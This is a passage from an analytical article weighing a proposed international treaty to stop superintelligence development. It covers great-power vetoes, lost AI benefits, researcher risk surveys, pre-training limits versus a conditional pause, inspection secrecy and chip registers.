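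Their reply persuades only people who expect a company or government to build superintelligence soon and keep control of it. It also barely addresses the power the regime would give Washington and Beijing. The two governments could refuse other countries' training runs and block appeals against their decisions. The draft would let them add members to the council, but they seem to have little reason to share a veto unless another country had something they needed, such as control over part of the chip supply.

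A second loss would be the benefits of AI that nobody would be allowed to build. The draft would leave existing models in use and encourage specialised work in fields such as medicine and climate research. Scher and colleagues admit that people would still lose useful abilities, that markets would suffer and that the United States would give up its lead. They reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. But a government that put the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably prefer the conditional treaty, which stops only the models that fail.

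That treaty has its own weakness, because a pause would come only after testers had recognised the danger. Scher and colleagues want limits to apply before training because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A government's choice between the two designs therefore depends on how much it trusts the tests and how much risk it sees.

Inspection may be the hardest part for governments to accept, because inspectors could learn trade or military secrets. The superintelligence draft would have inspectors examine data under supervision and bar them from removing storage devices. It would also let sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring than on foreign inspectors. But a rival would be most suspicious of those sites, so each concession to secrecy would make the agreement less reassuring.

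With a register of chips, other governments would also know where to strike. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since chips in known places are easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. Iran has complained of a similar risk from nuclear inspections. A government would have to believe, before the agreement had given it any reason to, that its rivals would use the register only against a real violation.
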